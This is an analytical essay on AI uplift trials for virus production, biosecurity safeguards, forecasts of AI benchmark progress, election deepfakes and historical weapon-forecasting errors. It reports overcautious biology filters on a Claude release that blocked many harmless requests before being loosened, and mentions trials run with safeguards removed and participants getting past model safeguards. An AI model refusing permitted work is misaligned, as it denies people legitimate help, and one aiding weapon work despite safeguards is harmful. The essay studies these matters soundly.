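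The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, and they used a harmless virus. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

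The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI could have more than doubled a beginner's chances or cut them by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

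The separate tasks give more information because more people completed them:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. It also reached the cell-growing goal about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the work into smaller steps, they found that for nearly every step, more people in the AI group had completed it. These steps are not independent evidence, however, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

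Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible, which seems right.

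### What the forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The medians come from Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
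| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups forecast too high, and the people who knew most about virology made the largest errors. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that one trial cannot show whether forecasting skill generally leads to more accurate predictions than expertise does.

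The forecast of 27% was about five times too high, partly because the median forecaster thought beginners with only the internet would succeed almost twice as often as they did. The rest of the error came from expecting AI to more than double the success rate. The trial is much better evidence against the first belief than the second. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the confidence interval includes a doubling, so the forecasters may have been less wrong about AI than about how hard the work is.

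The virologists' median forecasts were far too high, but they implied that AI would raise success by only a third, which is close to what Hong and colleagues later estimated from all the tasks together. With only 17 virologists, that match could easily be luck. Their forecasts may have been too high because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and reconsidered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, thirty kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

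The forecast may have changed so little after such a large surprise because the trial tested only one route to an outbreak. The question also covered laboratory accidents, as well as attacks by states and trained scientists, who would not need the kind of help the trial measured. The forecasters did think beginners' success mattered. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%.

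The forecasters also predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Because they overestimated one result, they may now expect too little from newer models.

### Beginners at a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that AI helped much more. It gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had several AI models and others had only the internet. AI made the beginners 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

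The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, meaning one group's odds of a right answer divided by the other's. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large improvement, and even the bottom of the interval is a substantial effect. On the virology test that experts had expected to last until after 2030, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while specialists scored 22%.

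AI helped on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and people without AI did slightly better. This suggests that much of the benefit came from finding and applying published knowledge, though an omission in the instructions makes the result on the eighth set less reliable.

Only ten people answered most of the study's written questions, participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. None of these weaknesses seems likely to explain an effect this big. The more serious problem is applying the result to weapons, because a beginner can get a high score by copying a correct answer from a model, but making a weapon also requires someone to carry out the answer in a laboratory.

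### From advice to laboratory work

Some of the gap between the two studies comes from skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a beginner what a careful movement or a healthy culture looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

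Even good advice does not make an experiment run faster, so having the manual skills does not remove every limit on AI's help. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a survey in which trained scientists used AI a great deal but found it less useful in the laboratory.

The beginners also used the models poorly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong. In the computer study, models working alone often beat beginners working with them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, while beginners who could consult them scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

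Deferring to the models would have been a worse strategy in the laboratory, where they were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Each participant had to choose suitable materials and a method before any hands-on work, and a model should be able to solve that sort of problem.

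The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate from 21% to 41%.

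Newer models might have helped participants more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If good advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If a third of those had also completed the other core tasks, as in the trial, the overall success rate would have been about 11% instead of 5%.

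That is a generous estimate, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the others. Even so, it is well below the 27% that forecasters expected for 2025. Better advice could double the success rate and still leave most beginners unable to finish.

Manual skill might matter less if machines did the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites systems that have planned and carried out physical experiments by themselves, and tests in which AI agents beat the median expert at some laboratory-automation tasks. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) describes a new test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model could complete alone. A simulation omits many things that go wrong in practice, so it cannot replace a trial with real equipment. Nobody appears to have published a repeat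 of the Active Site trial with 2026 models.

### Experts and beginners as threats

The trial's participants also had advantages and handicaps that an attacker would not. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and used a virus that was easier to make than many dangerous ones. But participants could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum, and had to stop after eight weeks. It is hard to say which differences matter more. The trial also did not test whether anyone could obtain a dangerous virus or spread it, which an attack would also require.

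Its largest omission is trained biologists. There are far more beginners than experts, so a little help for each beginner could matter a great deal. A hypothetical country of 300 million people might include 200,000 biologists with doctorates. If one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, there would be 300 potential attackers among the public and 0.2 among the biologists. The biologists would pose the greater danger only if each attacker among them was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as one from the public.

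For very difficult attacks, such a difference is plausible. A beginner may have almost no chance of success, while an expert's chance is low. Groups can also recruit the people they need, as Aum Shinrikyo did, though its biological attacks still failed. Experts can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, so they may benefit from a new model before beginners do. A company that waited for beginners to succeed in a trial might learn too late that its model already helps experts.

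The evidence on experts comes mostly from written plans. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, none of them weapons specialists, to write a complete protocol for making a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. They were significantly better than protocols written with only the internet.

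Even the best plan had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. An average of 4.3 critical failures is progress, but one is enough to make a plan fail. In practice, scientists notice failures and revise their plans. A plan with fewer mistakes should take fewer attempts to fix, though the trial did not measure this.

The numbers are also noisy because the groups were small. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. People using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they had an extra day.

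Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos Preview would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists valued its ability to summarise weeks of reading in one session. They also found that it tended to propose needlessly complicated plans and often developed bad ideas without challenging them.

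A model with those faults would help people who can recognise a bad plan more than people who cannot. Several of the specialists had the opposite impression, that it helped most with the subjects they knew least about, but one pointed out that they were also least likely to notice its errors in those subjects.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed, but objected that the decision relied on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had not described any independent check.

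That September Anthropic also reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, both describe the company blocking the scientists. Much research on disease could support a weapon, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building one. The largest laboratory trial had studied beginners, so it did not test how much AI helps scientists like these.

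### Safeguards before proof

Companies had to choose their safeguards before most of this evidence existed. In May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, according to *System card* (2025), its report on the model's tests.

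One reason was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Claude with its safeguards removed did notably better. The trial was very small and tested written plans, but few companies had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

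Opus 4 was later one of the models tested in the Active Site trial, which found no clear benefit for beginners. The safeguards may therefore have come before the model could help beginners much. That does not make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic was using a planning figure. By 2026 it was treating several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. No laboratory trial has confirmed this, but the company had already been running its protections for a year.

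METR's account of the lessons from the trial recommends that companies build safeguards before the result is in. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company that waited for a result would be building safeguards for a model it had already replaced. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests companies can do before each release. It adds that this only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that anyone can download.

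It is uncertain how much the safeguards help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the models also had protections against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are guesses, and the second covers both measures together, so they do not show what a filter on an AI model would achieve alone.

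Zhang and colleagues found that almost 90% of their participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. But only 11% used Opus 4, so the result is weak evidence about that model's stricter protections. Some participants may also have had trouble without mentioning it.

Unlike Britain's gas masks, these precautions get in the way of useful work. Questions about dangerous viruses often come from people trying to treat or prevent disease. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its filters sent many kinds of biology questions to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the release, called the range sometimes comically broad. In August the company cut these blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it kept them for virology and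 toxicology.

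## Forecasts of AI's abilities and of its effect on elections

The virology test is one of many that AI passed sooner than experts expected. Since 2021 several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and compared them with the results, and most of the forecasts were too low. Many people also warned that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections through fake videos and cheap propaganda, but researchers who studied those elections found little sign of disruption.

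### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting AI's best scores on four benchmarks. One benchmark, MATH, contains competition problems for school students, and AI could then solve 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected this score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were far outside what the forecasters had thought likely.

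The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published the winning result on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters had expected only 21% by 2023 and 52% by 2025, so their forecasts would soon have been far too low anyway.

Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt had also commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used different software that let it enter any range. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50% on MATH by 2026, and AI did so in 2022.

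Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. In 2021 the forecasts for 2025 had seemed surprisingly high to him, and at least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because AI was nowhere near solving it. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether AI could recognise objects in pictures subtly altered to fool it.

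Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the next round. By June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about equal at the top. The AI experts in a separate tournament ranked next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters, with Hypermind last. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%, although simply combining two methods already published at the time should have given about 74%.

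The ranking is based on two questions. The tournament's participants had not forecast 2023, so Steinhardt had to compare their forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users expected a year later. His own performance is easier to trust because he had written down his reasons in advance. Most of the improvements he listed happened, though he forgot that developers usually also train larger models on more data.

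### The 2022 tournament

The tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted everything from benchmark scores to human extinction. By September 2025 its organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

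| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One such surprise would be weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would learn to reason would have been wrong about all four.

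Both the superforecasters and the experts expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so the superforecasters were not simply cautious about new technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.6 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million tons.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, though, that rule would have done worst of all. The organisers also hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

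### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters improved once they had seen a few years of rapid progress. At the start of 2025, 421 people filled in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

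| | Start of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

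OpenAI's o3 model had already raised some of the starting scores by the time people answered, to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench, so the forecasters had a smaller rise to predict than the table suggests. Even so, these are good forecasts of ability. The two largest proportional errors were about things other than test scores. Customers spent nearly twice as much as forecast, and the public worried less than a third as much as forecast.

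The improvement did not last through 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored the forecasts of several panels along with Todd's own. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of his fellow panellists, but it reached 94% in September. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year before that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach 60% by 2030.

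METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, meaning the time they take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

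Todd has a stake in this argument, because he wrote in 2025 that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030. But the panels recorded their forecasts before the results were known, so the main risk of bias is in his choice of examples. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen.

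No single group of forecasters was best at both tasks. In forecasts of the laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, superforecasters made the smallest errors and the virologists the largest, but on benchmarks superforecasters did worse than the experts. A good record of predicting what AI can do may be weak evidence that someone can predict its effects.

Rapid recent progress also makes forecasts hard to score. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, appeared in March 2026. Ordinary people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. A forecast of 65% would have been about 2 points too high on the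 standard setup and about 35 points too low on the other.

In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Progress was just as fast on the previous version of the test, where the winning score in a yearly competition rose from 24% to 91% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

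### Forecasts that ran too high

For most of AI's history, the best-known forecasts were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

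Driverless cars also arrived later than forecast. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis the following year. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Waymo, Google's sister company, arranged in 2018 to buy up to 82,000 vehicles. It began carrying the public without drivers in 2020, but in late 2025 it was running only about 2,500 vehicles. The cars could drive well on most journeys years before anyone could show that they were safe on nearly all of them.

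The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks eleven prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged only one, the Olympiad gold medal, a success. One failure was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists, but ten years later hospitals still could not hire enough of them. The website also counted as failures Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within months.

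The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so its success rate of one in five may understate the accuracy of forecasts in general. Hinton's advice also depended on more than AI's ability, since radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals could use AI to read more scans instead of employing fewer people.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a better test because it made many dated predictions. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace it described, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the middle of 2025, and the best model got 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was slightly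 too low. At 75% of the pace, the 33 months of events from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take 44 months and end in late 2028. That would be a small error for such an extreme forecast, if the remaining steps happen at all.

A 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their forecasts had been about right on the whole, neither too early nor too late. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of papers and several economic measures, a split like the one in the AI Digest survey.

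Recent forecasts of when general AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, but they have changed a lot. Metaculus users expected it in 2049 when asked in 2021, and in 2033 two years later, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* A forecast that moves sixteen years in two years had weak support, though the newer date may also be wrong. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose dates deserve trust.

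### GPT-2 and fake news

One of the first warnings about the effects of language models came from a developer, OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, which could continue any passage a user gave it. It withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

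GPT-2 could write convincingly. In a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72% of one group found a news article by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for a real one from the *New York Times*. But by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model can explain only part of this, because in August two Brown University graduates published a replica they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. A flood of propaganda also didn't follow once anyone could download the original.

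OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment and said it was unsure whether the decision was right, so it was planning for a bad case more than predicting one. The precaution did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model that few of them urgently needed. But it was a poor guide to how much harm cheap text would do, because states that wanted false stories could already pay people to write them, as Russia had done before the 2016 American election.

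### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

By 2024 AI could also produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos of real people. About half the world's population lived in countries that held elections that year. In January the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

Some cases were alarming. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik studied the case and found little basis for the many reports suggesting that the recording had swung the vote, because several other things could explain the result. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice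 told them not to vote in the primary. Biden won it easily, although his name was not on the ballot. The political consultant behind the call said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

Researchers who looked for a wider effect did not find one. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, reported in May 2024 that it had found AI interference in 19 of 112 recent or coming national elections, with no clear sign that it had changed a result. After the American election in November, the institute again found no evidence of a decisive effect, but stressed that there was little data on how voters had responded. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, such as the AI newsreaders that journalists in Venezuela used to avoid arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that most of the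 deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

AI also accounted for only a small part of the false information. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, collected about a thousand false claims about the 2024 election and found that roughly 6% involved AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of what fact-checkers had flagged on its platforms during that year's main elections. Meta has a reason to play the problem down, and both counts miss any fake good enough to escape notice. But a fake that changed a national election would have to reach many people, some of whom would probably have checked it.

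The warnings may have helped limit the harm. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls, many states passed laws on deepfakes, and OpenAI blocked about 250,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of the candidates in the month before the vote. But anyone could download other image generators that had no such restrictions, so these measures are unlikely to be the main reason AI disrupted the election so little.

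The one major election to collapse that year did so for reasons other than deepfakes. Romania's constitutional court cancelled the presidential vote in December after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for a little-known candidate. The campaign needed an audience, which deepfakes do not supply, and the intelligence documents were mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers.

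### Measuring persuasion

The effect of deepfakes on an election is hard to measure because there is no otherwise identical election without them for comparison. A persuasive campaign might move the vote by half a percentage point, while opinion polls routinely miss by two or three. Experiments can do better, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in how people vote, researchers would need about 39,000 people who saw the AI material and another 39,000 who did not.

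Effects too small to detect can still decide an election. In 2024 Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes in all. If half of that margin in each state had gone to Kamala Harris instead, she would have won the presidency. That is about 115,000 people out of some 155 million voters, or less than one in a thousand. Researchers who find no effect can therefore rule out a large shift across the country but not a small one in decisive states, though most of the warnings had been about much larger effects.

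There is good reason to expect AI's effect on elections to be small. Persuasion, like the attacks described in threat models for weapons, takes several steps. Somebody has to make a message, get it to undecided voters, and change some of their minds. AI makes the message much cheaper to produce, but producing it was rarely the obstacle. Suppose a campaign spends $1 million on a television advertisement, $50,000 of it on filming and the rest on airtime. If AI made the filming free, the campaign could buy about 5% more airtime.

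Online posts are free to publish, but they compete for people's limited attention. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russian accounts that posted on Twitter before the 2016 US election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the posts and that these users were mostly strong Republicans already, so ten times as many posts would mostly have reached the same people. They also found no measurable relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's views or votes.

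Even messages that reach undecided voters do little. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that advertising and personal contact had an average effect of zero on general-election votes. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier used similar evidence to argue that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Events in 2024 mostly supported their argument.

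The best evidence on the other side is a 2025 study in *Nature*, which indicates that AI can persuade people who listen to it. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk about the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the usual effect of a video advertisement. In Canada and Poland the effects were about ten points.

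However, the researchers had paid those people to listen, and a campaign would have trouble getting its opponents to spend several minutes with its chatbot. That limit would disappear if voters chose to ask a chatbot whom to support. The danger would then come more from whoever controls a popular model's answers than from large numbers of fakes, and counting deepfakes would not detect that influence.

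They would also miss politicians who dismiss real evidence as fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could win back some support by calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but that this did not work when people had seen a video. That may change as voters learn how easy it is to fake videos.

### The 2026 midterms

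Campaigns used AI far more in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that the journalism institute Poynter had counted $187 million spent on promoting AI-generated advertisements. This was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which was therefore about $60,000. Some campaigns only used AI in place of stock footage, but others made deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. *Fortune* reported that more than 70% of the 220 AI videos found by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, did not disclose the use of AI.

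Predictions in 2024 that AI would soon be common in campaigns were right, if a little early. But the spending is only what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, so it does not measure persuasion, and without AI they would presumably have shown other advertisements. It was also a small part of the total, since the research firm AdImpact had projected nearly $11 billion of political advertising for the two years up to the election.

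Groups affiliated with the Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertisements, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. This result does not show whether the advertisements worked, because the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done with ordinary footage. They may have gained a little from AI and lost anyway. Campaigns had reason to use AI video even if it persuaded no better than filmed video, because it is much cheaper to make.

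## Why the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters have lately underestimated what AI can do and, in elections and the laboratory trial with beginners, overestimated what would follow. Forecasters of new weapons also made errors in both directions:

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Factor that failed | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Britain, 1937 | 600,000 deaths in 60 days | About 41,000 in eight months | Deaths per ton, rate of bombing | Too high |
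| Knock-out blow, 1921–39 | Surrender within days or weeks | Britain, Germany and Japan fought on for months or years | Link from damage to surrender | Too high |
| Gas on London, 1928 | Forty tons would kill everyone in the centre | Germany used none, and the dose would only have irritated people | Harm per ton | Too high |
| Future gases, 1929 | Nobody likely to find deadlier ones | First nerve agent in 1936 | Capability | Too low |
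| German rocket, 1943 | 108,000 deaths in a month | 2,754 in about seven months | Size of warhead, deaths per ton | Too high |
| Submarines against merchant ships, 1913 | No civilised power would sink them this way | Germany did within three months of going to war | Probability of use | Too low |
| Submarine blockade, 1916 | Britain asks for peace within five months | Britain fought on | Countermeasures and spare shipping | Too high |
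| Atomic energy, 1933 | "Moonshine" | Atomic bomb in 1945 | Capability | Too low |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 20,000 deaths | 70,000 to 140,000 | Share of people in shelters | Too low |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yield of 6 million tons | 15 million tons | Capability | Too low |
| Nuclear powers by 1975 | 15 or 20 | Six or seven | Number of governments that wanted a bomb | Too high |
| Large drones, 2020 | Would evade modern air defences | Russia shot down many once it had organised its defences | Countermeasures | Too high |
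| Small drones, 2022 | Tactical effects at most | Most casualties in Ukraine by 2025 | Scale of use | Too low |
| Cyberattacks, 2012–22 | Crippled power, water and transport | Far less damage than missiles did | Harm per attack, speed of repair | Too high |

Eight of these forecasts were too high and six were too low. In four cases, the main error was about what the weapon could do, and three of those four forecasts were too low. In the other ten, the main error was in a later step, such as estimating how many people each ton would kill, and seven of those ten were too high.

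### Testing the explanations

Several forecasts that were too high were based on very few attacks. The British estimate of bombing deaths came from sixteen raids, the rocket estimate from one bomb on a London suburb, and the claims about large drones from a single 44-day war. In each case the attacks had been unusually deadly or successful.

Narrow evidence can also make a forecast too low. Rutherford knew one way to split atoms and ruled out all others. The analysts who dismissed small drones in 2022 judged them by the short range and light payloads of the ones they knew. Narrow evidence can therefore cause errors in either direction, depending on which evidence the forecaster has.

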